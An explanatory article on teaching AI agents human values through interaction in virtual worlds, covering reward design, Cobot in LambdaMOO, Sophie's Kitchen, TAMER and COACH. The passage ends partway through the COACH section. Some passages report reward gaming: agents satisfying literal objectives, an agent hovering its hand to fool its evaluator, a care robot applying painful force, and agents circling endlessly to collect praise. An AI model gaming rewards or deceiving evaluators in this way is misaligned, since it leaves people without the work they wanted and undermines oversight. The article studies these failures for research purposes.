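# Teaching AI agents human values through interaction in virtual worlds

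## What it means to teach an agent values inside a virtual world

Teaching AI agents human values through interaction in virtual worlds is one approach to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with what people want and care about. A *virtual world* is a simulated place, in text or in 3D, where people and software agents act through characters and affect each other. Researchers put an agent in such a world with people who show it things, ask it for things, correct it and react to it, much as adults do with a child. They then train the agent on what those people did, instead of writing down how it should behave. These experiments go back at least to 2000, when a software agent joined a text-only online community, and they continue today in 3D games. Most of the resulting agents have learned skills, obedience or narrow preferences. It is still unclear whether the method can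 teach values in a fuller sense, partly because it is hard to say what would count as having learned a value.

A person sitting on a sofa in a simulated living room types a request for an agent in the same room to put the cup near them. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (DeepMind Interactive Agents Team, 2022) uses almost the same example. People can phrase the request in many ways and an agent can fulfil it in many ways, the colour of the cup is irrelevant, and "near" has no fixed meaning. DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022) gives a similar example, in which someone who asks for a ball "close to the box" probably does not want it inside the box, even though that is as close as the ball can get.

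The request leaves out a great deal that most people would fill in correctly without noticing. The agent has to work out which cup the person means and that "near" means within reach of someone sitting down. It also has to work out that it can put the cup on a side table but not on a sofa cushion, that the cup should stand upright, and that it should avoid knocking over the lamp on the way. If the person is sorting crockery rather than thirsty, "near" means something different.

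### Why hand-written rewards fail

An *agent* is a program that observes an environment and chooses actions in it. In the living room, it receives images and the typed request, and it chooses movements, grabs and words. Its *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, for choosing the next action from what it has observed. A *reward* is a number that scores the agent's latest step, such as 1 when the cup comes to rest in a good place and 0 at every other moment. *Reinforcement learning* adjusts the policy by trial and error to maximise the total reward over time.

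Later rewards usually count for less in that sum. The *discount factor*, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that controls what *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes as a trade-off between shorter-term and longer-term rewards. The agent maximises

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. Suppose the agent acts 15 times a second, as DeepMind's do, and needs ten seconds to deliver the cup. The reward then lies 150 steps away. With γ = 0.99 it is worth about 0.22 at the outset. With γ = 0.9 it is worth less than a millionth, and almost any small immediate reward would outweigh it.

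A programmer who wants an agent to bring someone a cup might reward it whenever the cup is within half a metre of the person. The agent could earn that reward by dropping the cup on the person's foot, or by pushing the person towards the cup. The programmer can rule out both and still forget to require that the cup be upright. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collects around 60 cases in which an agent satisfied its literal objective without doing what its designers intended. In one, the designers wanted a red Lego block on top of a blue one and rewarded the agent for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. Better learning algorithms can make this problem worse, because they may find loopholes that weaker ones would miss.

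Language models can now help programmers by writing reward code, examining how the trained policy behaves and revising the code. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, reports that the resulting rewards typically far surpass human-written ones. But these rewards can also go wrong. Two of the researchers watched recordings of trained agents and rated whether each had done its task and whether it had done so naturally, in the way they expected. One simulated care robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the arm with over 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. Two raters are a very small panel, though few people would dispute that this robot behaved badly. The raters also agreed more closely on whether a task was done (a correlation of 0.83) than on whether it was done naturally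 (0.54), so naturalness is hard even for people to judge.

Researchers turned to interaction mainly because judging an outcome is often easier than specifying it. The person on the sofa may be unable to define "near" but can see at once whether the cup is in the right place. In *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), DeepMind's Interactive Agents Group argued that researchers can accept that "useful" and "good" are ambiguous and subjective, and rely on human judges. Those judges can err. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent with a grasping task that learned to hover its hand between the camera and the object, which fooled the person evaluating it.

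### Learning from what people do

The simplest way to learn from people is *behavioural cloning*, which trains a policy to predict the action a person took in the same situation. Researchers record many people fetching cups, and the network learns to reproduce their movements. The method needs no reward. Its weakness, as DeepMind notes, is that it treats every moment as equally important, so walking across the carpet counts as much in training as releasing the cup.

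*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers from behaviour the reward the person seems to be pursuing, and the agent can then pursue that reward by its own means. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the problem inherently ill-posed, because several reward functions can lead to the same best policy. For example, someone who always sets the cup on a coaster by their right hand may care about the hand, the coaster or the distance from the laptop. All three explanations fit as long as nothing on the desk moves, but if the coaster is moved, they imply different places to put the cup.

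A *reward model* is a network that learns from human judgements and supplies reward in place of a person. People watch the agent do a task, such as carrying cups, and mark where things went better or worse. The network learns to predict their marks, and reinforcement learning then uses its predictions as reward. DeepMind's Playhouse agents learned first by cloning human behaviour and then from a reward model. Cloning comes first because an untrained agent rarely succeeds, which leaves people almost nothing to judge. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a person has to watch about a thousand to see one success.

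### What people's signals reveal

These methods draw on different kinds of evidence. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, sort human feedback by its intent. People evaluate, instruct and describe, and they also react with no intention of teaching anyone. *Evaluative feedback* is a person's signal that what the agent did was good or bad. In the living room, the main signals might look like this:

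| Signal | Example | What it reveals | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The person carries a cup to the side table | This way of acting was better than the alternatives | Which feature of it mattered |
| Instruction | "Put the cup near me" | The outcome the person wants now | Everything the person took for granted |
| Stated rule | "No cups on the piano" | What to do in cases that have not come up yet | The reason, and so the exceptions |
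| Correction | The person slides the cup back from the table's edge | The new position is better than the old | Whether the old one was dangerous or merely awkward |
| Praise or blame | "Good", "no" | Whether the agent did better or worse than expected | Which part of its behaviour earned the remark |
| Ordinary reaction | The person grimaces, or gets up to fetch the cup | Something probably went wrong | What it was, and whether the agent caused it |

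Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that one formula can cover most of this variety. They treat each signal as a choice from a set of options, including options that nobody mentioned. A person who switches a robot off could have left it running, so the robot should infer that what it was about to do was worse than stopping. Even shoes lined up by the door are evidence, because somebody went to the trouble of arranging them. The formula assumes that people tend towards the better option without always taking it:

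P(option) ∝ exp(β × reward of that option)

Here β stands for how reliably the person chooses well. Suppose a cup by the hand is worth one unit more than a cup at the table's edge. A person with β = 0 picks between the two at random, one with β = 1 picks the better place 73% of the time, and one with β = 3 does so 95% of the time. The agent observes a choice and infers which rewards would have made it likely.

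The inference is only as good as the agent's guess about what options the person had. If a person put a cup on the floor because no table was in reach, an agent that overlooks this will conclude that people like cups on floors. Some choices also give no information about things that matter. A person's choice between two routes to the same goal, one across a rug and one around it, gives the agent evidence about the rug but not about the goal.

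### Skills, preferences, norms and values

An agent could learn at least four different things from such signals. A *skill* is the ability to bring about a result, such as finding the cup, gripping it and setting it down upright. A *preference* is what a particular person would choose in a particular situation, such as having the cup on the left with the handle turned towards them. A *norm* is a rule of conduct, often unwritten, that a group upholds by approval and disapproval. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) mentions rules about how close to stand to someone in conversation, which would also be useful to an agent delivering a cup. A *value* is a lasting standard, such as fairness or care for others, that guides choices across many situations. An agent that acted on care for others would move hot tea out of a toddler's reach without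 being asked, and the same standard would affect how it played a card game with a beginner.

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022) uses this breadth to distinguish values from norms and attitudes, which usually concern specific actions, objects or situations. He adds that people rank their values, and that their actions reflect a trade-off among the values relevant to a situation.

Success at one of the four is weak evidence of success at another. DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team trained some agents with programmed rewards on six simple tasks, such as putting one named object next to another. The agents did well on those tasks but poorly on the requests that people actually made, so even solid skill at the tasks did not carry over to doing what someone wants. The gap between preferences and values is wider. Schwartz (2023), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*,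 warns survey researchers that it is "hazardous" to infer people's values from their opinions on specific matters, because several values may lie behind the same opinion. Someone who names free speech as the most important goal for the country may be tolerant of others, or may belong to an intolerant fringe group that fears the government. To infer values from opinions, a researcher has to ask about many areas of life and look for consistency across the answers, which may not exist.

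The same holds for an agent's teachers. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, point out that a person who puts career before relationships looks the same from outside whether the cause is ambition or social pressure. Recorded choices reflect habits, fads and addictions as well as values, and an observer can't tell which is which from the choices alone.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that values are more than preferences, so a reward model would not capture them just by having more preference data. A preference ranks options without giving the reasons for the ranking, and an agent that lacks those reasons is unlikely to extend the ranking to new options in ways the person would endorse. Step-by-step rewards also have trouble with standards that stretch over time. If the agent has promised to bring the cup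 after a phone call, the reward for bringing it depends on a promise that the present state of the room may not show. The paper does accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh everything on one scale. Placing cups is plausibly such a task, but caring for the person who drinks from them is not obviously one.

Training on human feedback tends to blur these distinctions further. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) object that the standard method for language models treats a deep moral commitment and a passing taste as the same kind of signal. They also analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wanted from AI. Truthfulness came first, at 49%, but some people meant claims with sources, some meant expert opinion and some wanted unpopular views included. An agent that learned "truthfulness" from one of these groups might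 disappoint the others.

An agent may also know a value without acting on it. It may correctly predict that people will call an act unfair and still do it whenever that earns more reward. Good evidence that an agent has learned a value would therefore have to come from how it behaves in many different situations, including some where the value conflicts with an instruction or another value.

### Why researchers use virtual worlds, and what they give up

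An agent learning by trial and error in a virtual world can make mistakes without damaging anything real. Quanta Magazine's *By Exploring Virtual Worlds, AI Learns in New Ways* reports that reinforcement learning usually takes millions of attempts to learn something meaningful, which can mean years on a real robot, while thousands of simulated agents can train at once, faster than real time and with no danger to bystanders. The gain in speed is smaller when people do the teaching, because they type no faster in a simulation than in a real room.

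The computer can also record everything that happens, including each image the agent receives, each action it takes, each line of chat and the exact position of the cup. To collect the same data in a family kitchen, a laboratory would need cameras and sensors throughout the room and a family willing to live with them.

People and agents can also have similar bodies in a virtual world. In *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, the agents moved with much the same mouse and keyboard controls as the human players, and a single "grab" action picked things up and put them down, so researchers could train an agent directly on the players' inputs. With a physical robot, they would first have to translate the motion of a human arm into the motion of a robot arm.

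The drawback of a virtual world is that it is simplified. The computer scientist Daniel Yamins, who helped build one such simulator, told Quanta Magazine that "it's much less real than the real world, even the best simulator". If the designers left out heat, weight and breakage, an agent can't learn from playing with cups that tea scalds or that a full cup needs a steadier hand than an empty one. Better simulators can narrow this gap for skills.

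The harder problem in teaching values is that the people in a virtual world know it is not real. The world is safe to learn in because nothing there can really be hurt, but much of what people value concerns things that can be hurt. Someone who would shout if a real cup of tea tipped towards a child may laugh when a virtual cup falls, or push another off the table to see what the agent does. The agent then learns from that behaviour instead of from the person's reaction to real danger.

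## Cobot: an agent rewarded and punished by the residents of an online community

Some people care a great deal about what happens in a virtual world, even though they know it is not real. LambdaMOO is a world made entirely of text. Pavel Curtis, a researcher at Xerox PARC in California, started it in 1990 and modelled it on his own house. Visitors read a description of the room their character is in and type what the character says and does, and everyone else in the room reads the result. Residents wrote most of the commands, known as verbs, and built most of the rooms and objects.

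Many residents had known each other for years. 50 Years of Text Games' *LambdaMOO*, a history of the place, describes friendships, romances and rivalries, and an incident in 1993 in the Living Room, one of the main public rooms. A player used a programmed "voodoo doll" to make it look as if two women's characters were doing violent and sexual things to each other. The women felt violated, though nobody had touched them. The community argued over what conduct to allow and who had the power to expel people, and Curtis set up a system of petitions and votes. When researchers later put a learning agent in the same room, the residents already had norms and a history of arguing about them.

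Charles Isbell, Michael Kearns, Satinder Singh, Christian Shelton, Peter Stone and Dave Kormann, most of them at AT&T's research laboratories, developed Cobot. Isbell, Kearns and colleagues (2000) recount in *Cobot in LambdaMOO* that Isbell first spent several months as a resident, making friends, learning the etiquette and suggesting the idea of such an agent. Cobot joined in September 1999. It looked like any other character and spent most of its time in the Living Room, which usually held between five and twenty people.

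At first Cobot did almost nothing, and residents directed only about 3 in every 1,000 of the room's events at it. It spent a month counting who spoke to, hugged or teased whom, and then began to answer questions about the results. Its share rose to more than 50 in every 1,000 events, over double that of the next most popular character. Cobot was therefore already popular before the researchers asked anyone to train it, which is probably one reason they got any training data.

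Cobot also used its records to imitate people. LambdaMOO has a verb, "zap", for giving someone a static shock. A zap is a friendly greeting from some residents and a sign of extreme displeasure from others. Cobot could choose its reply by looking up how other people had responded to the same person, which is a modest way of learning a local custom by watching. Isbell, Kearns and colleagues (2006), in a longer account also called *Cobot in LambdaMOO*, describe this imitation as useful but report no measurements of it. They did measure the next stage, in which Cobot began to speak unprompted and residents could reward or punish its actions.

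### Nine actions and two strengths of reward

The experiment ran from 10 May to 10 October 2000, according to *Cobot*, a conference paper on the results by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues. Every few minutes Cobot chose one of nine actions, which included staying silent. Four of the actions raised a topic, either by announcing that Cobot wanted to discuss sports or politics or by quoting a sentence from the sports or politics pages of the *Boston Globe*. Cobot could also comment on the state of the room ("It sure is quiet") or introduce two people it had never seen interact.

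The remaining two actions started a "roll call", a word game popular in LambdaMOO. For example, someone tired of hearing about Monica Lewinsky would announce a "tired of Lewinsky" roll call, and everyone who felt the same would join in. Cobot made its own roll calls by taking either a noun or a verb phrase from the recent conversation.

The researchers wrote all nine actions themselves. Learning could change only how often Cobot chose each one and under what circumstances.

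Residents could use two new verbs, "reward" and "punish", to send Cobot a positive or negative number. The program also counted some ordinary social verbs as weaker signals, with "hug" as a small reward and "spank" as a small punishment. Residents had been hugging and spanking Cobot long before it could learn from them, and the researchers wanted training to fit these habits. The program credited each signal to whichever of the nine actions Cobot had taken most recently, and passed some of the credit back to earlier ones.

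Cobot's program could credit a reward to the wrong action, because it went by timing alone and not by the context a person would use to tell what a hug was for. Throughout the experiment, Cobot also answered questions and replied to remarks, and none of those replies were among the nine actions. If someone hugged Cobot for a helpful answer, the hug rewarded whatever roll call or newspaper quotation had come before it. *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000) accepts these mistaken rewards as noise.

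### A separate learner for each resident

Cobot's learning algorithm used *value functions*, which estimate how much reward an agent will collect from now on if it takes a given action in a given situation. ("Value" here has nothing to do with human values.) The researchers trained a separate value function for each resident, rather than a single one on everybody's feedback, and combined them according to who was in the room.

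Each resident's learner had its own description of the situation. It included how active that person was, how many of their usual companions were present, what sorts of verbs people had been using lately and whether anyone had recently started a roll call. The policy was a table of weights, one for each pairing of a feature with an action. In simplified form, the score of an action *a* was

score(*a*) = w₁ₐx₁ + w₂ₐx₂ + w₃ₐx₃ + …

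where each x is the present level of one feature and each w is a learned weight. A positive weight made the action more likely when that feature was high. One feature always had the value 1, so its weights recorded what the person liked regardless of circumstances.

Isbell and colleagues split the learning up in this way partly because people's tastes differed so much that Cobot could not succeed without taking account of who was present. A single learner could have received a list of the people in the room, but it would have had to learn that this list mattered more than anything else.

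Feedback was also scarce, at fewer than 700 events a month, and residents would lose interest unless they soon saw their training take effect. About 250 people, each either present or absent, can form roughly 10⁷⁵ combinations, far too many to learn about one by one. Separate learners let Cobot respond to combinations of people it had never encountered.

The researchers also expected a few residents to do far more training than the rest, and they did not want those few to control Cobot's behaviour for everyone. For the details of how to combine the learners they refer to Shelton, in *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning*. Shelton imagines a home entertainment system that picks television programmes for whoever is in the room, where each person has a dial for rewarding it. Someone who turns the dial up twice as far should not get twice the control. In Shelton's method,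 each person present therefore has a fixed amount of voting power:

P(*a*) = Σ αₛvₛ(*a*) / Σ αₛ

The sums run over the people present. For each person *s*, vₛ(*a*) is the share of their vote that goes to action *a*, and αₛ is the fraction of their voting power used in the current situation. A person's α values add up to 1 across all situations, so using more voting power in one situation leaves less for others. The algorithm votes on people's behalf, using what it has learned about their preferences, and adjusts the votes until no one could do better by voting differently.

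Simpler ways of combining people's preferences can fail badly. In one of Shelton's simulations, an agent moves around two loops that meet at a junction. One person rewards it for passing a door on the left loop, and the other for passing a door on the right. If the agent adds up the rewards, its best plan is to circle one loop forever, and the other person gets nothing. If it averages the two people's ideal policies, it dithers near the junction, because they want opposite things at almost every step. With votes, both people use most of their voting power at the junction, where the agent picks a direction at random and then completes the loop. Shelton tested the method only on small simulated problems like this one, which are much simpler than interacting with a room full of people.

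### What five months of training produced

Cobot took 63,123 of these unprompted actions in five months, about one every three and a half minutes. Residents rewarded or punished only 3,171 of them, or 5%. The feedback came from 254 residents, of whom 218 gave it 20 times or fewer and 15 gave it 50 times or more. One resident, whom the researchers call User M, gave feedback 594 times, nearly a fifth of the total.

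For the great majority of trainers, Cobot learned a policy that was close to choosing among the nine actions at random. Most had given too little feedback to reveal a strong preference, and Isbell and colleagues add that many may not have had one. The clearest exceptions were User M and another keen trainer, User S:

| | User M | User S | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions given feedback | 594 | 69 | – |
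| Total strength of feedback, ignoring sign | 607.63 | 105.93 | – |
| Favourite action | Roll call | Comment on the room | None |
| Probability of the favourite | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| Entropy of the policy | 0.03 | 1.93 | 2.2 |

*Entropy* measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices. It is 0 for an agent that always does the same thing and about 2.2 for one that picks evenly among nine actions. Roll calls account for two of the nine, but M's policy, with an entropy of only 0.03, put nearly all its probability on one of them. S's policy had a much weaker preference. It chose comments on the room more than three times as often as a random policy would and spread the rest of its choices almost evenly.

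Because of these learned policies, Cobot's choices shifted markedly towards M's or S's favourites when that person came into the Living Room, and returned to a more even mixture when they left. The size of the shift must have depended on how many other people were there. If Cobot simply averaged the policies of everyone present, and nobody else had a learned preference, M's favourite roll call would make up 29% of its choices in a room of five and 16% in a room of twenty, compared with 11% after M left. M therefore had some influence over what everyone else had to read, but far from complete control.

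A few residents had preferences that depended on the situation. User O especially disliked roll calls when there had already been several, or when Cobot kept repeating the same one. User C's preferences changed when everybody was starting roll calls at once. User P followed Cobot to its private room, trained it there alone, and seemed to want different things from it there than in public. The researchers found these cases by comparing the weights on each feature with the weights that applied regardless of circumstances, and looking for features whose weights pointed in a clearly different direction. The patterns made sense to the researchers, who had watched these residents, though they call this support anecdotal.

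For M and S, the ranking of actions by reward agreed almost perfectly with the ranking in the learned policy. This shows that the algorithm worked and that a patient trainer could shape Cobot's behaviour. It does not show that M and S enjoyed Cobot's company more as a result, because the policy was compared only with the rewards used to train it. Nobody could repeat the experiment either, since it depended on one community at one time. Isbell and colleagues called their results "preliminary but compelling" in 2000, which seems fair for the narrow claim that a trainer could shape Cobot's behaviour.

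### Why the average reward fell

Cobot's average reward went down over time. Average reward usually rises when reinforcement learning succeeds, so the experiment would have looked like a failure if reward had been the only measure.

Isbell and colleagues plotted both the net reward and the total amount of feedback, counting rewards and punishments alike. Both declined, for all residents together and for M and S separately. People rewarded and punished Cobot less and less. If they had simply turned against it, punishments would have replaced rewards and the total would not have fallen.

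The researchers attributed part of this to changing tastes. LambdaMOO's residents valued novelty, and a feature that delighted them in its first week could irritate them later, so the preferences Cobot was trying to learn kept changing. Isbell made a similar point twenty years later in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Charles Isbell*, arguing that people change over time and that a learning system has to operate among them for months, in conditions its designers can't control, to keep up.

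The other part of the explanation is that once Cobot was doing roughly what residents wanted, they saw no need to keep rewarding it or to punish an occasional mistake. A programmed reward doesn't taper off like this. The main evidence is that M and S both gave less feedback over time even though Cobot was matching their preferences. This evidence is only suggestive, because people also stop giving feedback when they are bored with training, and the logs can't distinguish boredom from contentment. Interviews with M and S might have settled the matter, but the papers report none.

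A lack of feedback is hard for a learning agent to interpret. Suppose M rewards every roll call in May but has stopped by August. M may like roll calls as much as ever, but an algorithm that records the missing rewards as zeros will lower its estimate of a roll call's value. It may then start fewer of them until M notices and complains. An agent that simply maximised reward might even do better by misbehaving now and then, so that people kept praising it for improving, though nothing in the Cobot papers suggests that this happened. Because people may stop rewarding behaviour they still like, the researchers could not tell from a falling reward whether Cobot was getting better or worse. Later researchers proposed several competing accounts of what an agent can learn from a person's praise.

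### Manners that Cobot did not learn

Cobot changed how people behaved in the Living Room in ways that had little to do with its training. Its statistics included a list of its favourite "playmates", the residents who interacted with it most, and people began competing to move up the list. Others competed to be the room's "most hugged". One resident, Sparklebug, boasted of having "worked SO hard to beat HFh", Isbell's character. Another discovered that a friend ranked seventh on their list while they ranked only nineteenth on the friend's, and announced that the two could no longer play together so much.

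This competition started before the reinforcement learning and may well have distorted it. The researchers had chosen hugs as a reward signal because people gave them naturally, but somebody who hugged Cobot to move up its list of playmates was also rewarding the last thing it had said, whether or not they had liked it.

Other residents complained that Cobot had filled the room with spam, and Isbell and colleagues acknowledge that some felt it had changed the place irreparably. The researchers had tried to prevent this by testing Cobot in a private room with a few friendly users, to see how often it should speak, before releasing it in public. They also had it whisper its answers so that only the person asking would see them. When these measures proved insufficient, they added a "silence" verb that let any resident stop Cobot from speaking aloud for a while, and they let a group of trusted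 regulars order it to ignore a particular player.

Cobot also needed privacy rules, because its counts of actions such as hugs were a record of residents' social lives. It recorded only what happened in its presence and did not repeat events word for word. Residents could generally ask only about themselves and their own relationships. They could also use an opt-out verb, after which Cobot left them out of its statistical models but still responded if they spoke to it.

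These restrictions are the closest Cobot came to respecting a community's norms, but it learned none of them. Isbell learned much of the etiquette by living in LambdaMOO, and the team wrote it into the program, adding rules as complaints came in. Staying silent was one of the nine actions, so people could in principle have taught Cobot to talk less, but the researchers set the interval between its choices.

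The residents taught Cobot conversational preferences, not moral values. User O's dislike of repeated roll calls came closest to a standard of good manners, but it was one person's taste in a word game. None of the nine actions gave Cobot a chance to be fair or unfair, or to give something up to help someone. Even a perfect record would therefore have been no evidence that Cobot had learned moral standards from the community, whose members had once argued bitterly about how to treat each other.

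Learning from each resident separately also made norms harder to learn. A norm applies no matter who is in the room, but Cobot stopped using M's preferences as soon as M left. A single learner for the whole community might have found rules that most residents shared. But because nearly a fifth of the feedback came from M, it might also have learned to start roll calls for everybody.

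## How agents should interpret human praise and blame: Sophie's Kitchen, TAMER and COACH

Cobot's algorithm treated a hug as something to collect, much like a point in a game. Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal of the MIT Media Lab doubted that people use praise that way. To see how untrained people would teach, they built a video game in which a simulated character named Sophie learns to bake a cake (*Socially Guided Machine Learning*, 2005).

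Sophie stands in a kitchen with a shelf, a table and an oven. Sophie has to put flour and eggs into a bowl, stir them with a spoon, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen can be in about 10,000 states, with two to seven actions available in each. A few mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, send Sophie back to the start.

Eighteen people tried to teach Sophie the recipe through feedback alone, without giving instructions. They dragged the mouse up to send a positive number or down to send a negative one, between −1 and 1, and could click on an object to show what the feedback was about. The experimenters paid each person between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the cake Sophie could bake unaided.

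Sophie learned by *Q-learning*, a standard form of reinforcement learning that, like Cobot's algorithm, uses a value function. The algorithm treated every message as reward for what Sophie had just done. It did not use the clicks on objects, which the researchers recorded only to learn what people were trying to communicate. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) report in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* that all but one of the 18 people succeeded. But many of them used the reward in ways that the algorithm could not interpret.

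### Praise as guidance and encouragement

Fifteen of the 18 players praised or scolded the bowl or the tray while it sat empty on the shelf. No step of the recipe ends with an empty bowl on the shelf, so the praise could hardly be for something Sophie had done well. The players wanted Sophie to pick the bowl up, but the algorithm credited the praise to Sophie's last action, which might have been putting down the spoon. For eight players, fewer than half of the messages about objects concerned the object Sophie had just used, even though the instructions had clearly stated that the messages were feedback.

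Players also gave more praise than blame. On average 69.8% of their rewards were positive, and most players favoured praise even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still doing badly. Some said they thought Sophie would learn better from encouragement. Others may have felt bad about scolding Sophie, or stopped because it didn't react.

Thomaz and colleagues had expected feedback to decline, as it did with Cobot, but it became more frequent over the first three quarters of training. In interviews, players said they gave more feedback once they noticed it was helping. They were also playing for money during one visit to a laboratory, whereas Cobot's residents had five months to lose interest, so the two results don't really conflict.

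Thomaz and Breazeal changed Sophie to suit these habits. A right-click drew a yellow square around an object, and Sophie then chose only among actions involving that object. At the start of the recipe, Sophie had seven options (five objects to pick up and two directions to turn), and right-clicking the bowl left only one. A separate channel let players send general encouragement, though the algorithm still treated it as ordinary reward.

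Before acting, Sophie also looked for a second at the object of each action it was considering, so a long pause showed the player that it was undecided and gave them time to point. The researchers also wanted Sophie to respond to a scolding at once, for example by putting down whatever it had just picked up. MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen*, a short summary of the project, reports that an agent designed around these habits learned more quickly and effectively. It gives no figures and does not separate the effects of the changes, but pointing probably helped a good deal because it ruled out so many wrong actions.

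### TAMER: predicting what the trainer will approve of

The redesign gave people more ways to communicate but still treated praise for past actions as ordinary reward. Peter Stone, who had worked on Cobot, and Bradley Knox, his colleague at the University of Texas at Austin, proposed treating it differently in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009). They called their method TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement".

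A programmed reward often arrives only at the end of a task, and the algorithm has to work out which earlier steps deserve the credit. Knox and Stone argued that an attentive person has already done this. One of their test tasks was Mountain Car, in which a car between two hills is too weak to drive straight up and has to roll back and forth to gather speed. A trainer who praises the car for reversing up the wrong hill has already considered where that will lead. The agent therefore has no need to add up future praise, and can simply do whatever it expects the person to approve of most:

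chosen action = the *a* with the highest Ĥ(*s*, *a*)

Here *s* is the situation, and Ĥ is the feedback the agent predicts the trainer would give for action *a*. Each time the trainer presses a key for "good" or "bad", the agent adjusts its prediction to bring it closer to the actual feedback. If the trainer keeps scolding one action, the predicted feedback for that action eventually drops below that for another, and the agent tries the other instead.

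When the trainer gives no feedback, TAMER changes nothing, so silence from a satisfied trainer does not count as a rating of zero. TAMER also allows for slow reactions. Hardly anyone can respond in under 0.2 seconds, and the car acted about every 0.15 seconds, so the program spread the feedback from each key press over the actions taken 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier.

Nine people trained agents to play Tetris. After two practice runs, their agents cleared an average of about 66 lines in the third game. An earlier method that learned from the game's score had needed 120 games to reach 50 lines. Other methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game, but only after thousands of games, so human teaching made early learning faster but led to much lower final performance. Nineteen people trained agents on Mountain Car, and the four without a computer science background did at least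 as well as the rest.

Knox and Stone told the trainers to aim for a high game score and then measured that score, so their experiments tested a skill. The results show that approval can teach an agent to play a game, but not that the agent learned anything the trainers themselves cared about.

### The agent that never finishes

TAMER's refusal to look ahead may seem wasteful. If feedback is reward in the ordinary sense, the agent should maximise its discounted sum,

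f₀ + γf₁ + γ²f₂ + γ³f₃ + …

where each f is the feedback for one step. Suppose a kind trainer gives +1 for every step that looks reasonable, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. An agent that finishes the task in three praised steps collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, and then the task ends and so does the praise. An agent that walks in a circle for ever collects

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10

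so it never finishes. To make finishing worthwhile, the trainer would have to give more than +10 for the last step.

Scolding may not fix this. Suppose the circle has four steps, and on each lap the trainer gives −1 for the step that leads away from the goal and +1 for each of the three that bring the agent back. Circling is then worth about 4.18, which is still more than 2.71, because the later praise outweighs the scolding. An agent with γ = 0, such as TAMER, compares only the immediate rewards, +1 for going forward and −1 for turning away, so it goes forward.

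Knox and Stone call these praised loops "positive circuits" in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, where they looked for them in data from real trainers. Such loops are likely because people tend to praise more than they blame. Of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents, 45 gave more praise than blame, including eight whose Tetris agents could not clear ten lines a game. Knox and Stone took the feedback models learned from the 19 Mountain Car trainers and gave them to an agent that did look ahead. With γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and with γ = 0.99, 18 did. The agents collected more predicted praise than before while failing at the task.

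The trainers whose feedback was used to build those models had been teaching a short-sighted agent, and might have taught a far-sighted one differently. So Knox and Stone ran a second experiment in which 42 people guided a simulated robot through a small maze, with γ set in advance at one of five levels. Training succeeded less often as γ rose. Many trainers adapted, and at the highest settings most gave more blame than praise, but 35 of the 42 still praised at least one loop.

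Sophie's discount factor, γ, was 0.75, which weakened the problem but did not remove it. At that setting, circling endlessly is worth 4 and finishing in three steps is worth 2.31. Seventeen of 18 players still succeeded, perhaps because people stop praising Sophie when they see it going in circles.

### What a short-sighted agent loses

An agent that considers only the next step can learn a route without learning its intended destination. The trainer has to approve or correct each stage, and if something blocks the route, the agent has no reason to look for another.

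In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) found a way to let the agent look ahead without getting stuck in loops. When the agent reached the goal of the maze, the program moved it back to the start and counted any further praise towards the same total, so finishing no longer ended the praise. In the earlier example, an agent that keeps finishing in three praised steps and starting again also collects 10, well above the 4.18 from the partly scolded circle.

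With this change, agents with γ = 0.99 learned the maze about as well as short-sighted ones and coped better when conditions changed. Knox and Stone blocked the route near its end for the agents that had learned it. Nine of the 19 agents with γ = 0.99 found another way to the goal, compared with none of those with γ at 0.7 or below. In another test, 18 of the 19 reached the goal from all ten starting points off the usual route. They seem to have learned something about what the trainer wanted, not just the steps. The far-sighted agents may also have visited more of the maze during training, which would explain some of the difference in the second test.

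The maze had only 30 squares, so the agent could recalculate the value of every square many times between steps, which isn't possible in larger worlds. When Knox and Stone used a method that mostly considered squares near the agent, the median number of steps before it first reached the goal rose from 70 to 250. This was probably again because people praised generously. Their praise made familiar squares look better than unexplored ones, which started at zero, so the agent stayed where it had already been praised.

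### COACH: praise as a comparison with what the agent usually does

TAMER in effect takes feedback as a statement of an action's long-term worth:

f = Q⋆(*s*, *a*)

Q⋆ is the total discounted reward that would follow if the agent took action *a* now and acted as well as possible afterwards. If people based their feedback on Q⋆, an action would earn the same response whether the agent was a beginner or an expert. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this prediction in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017).

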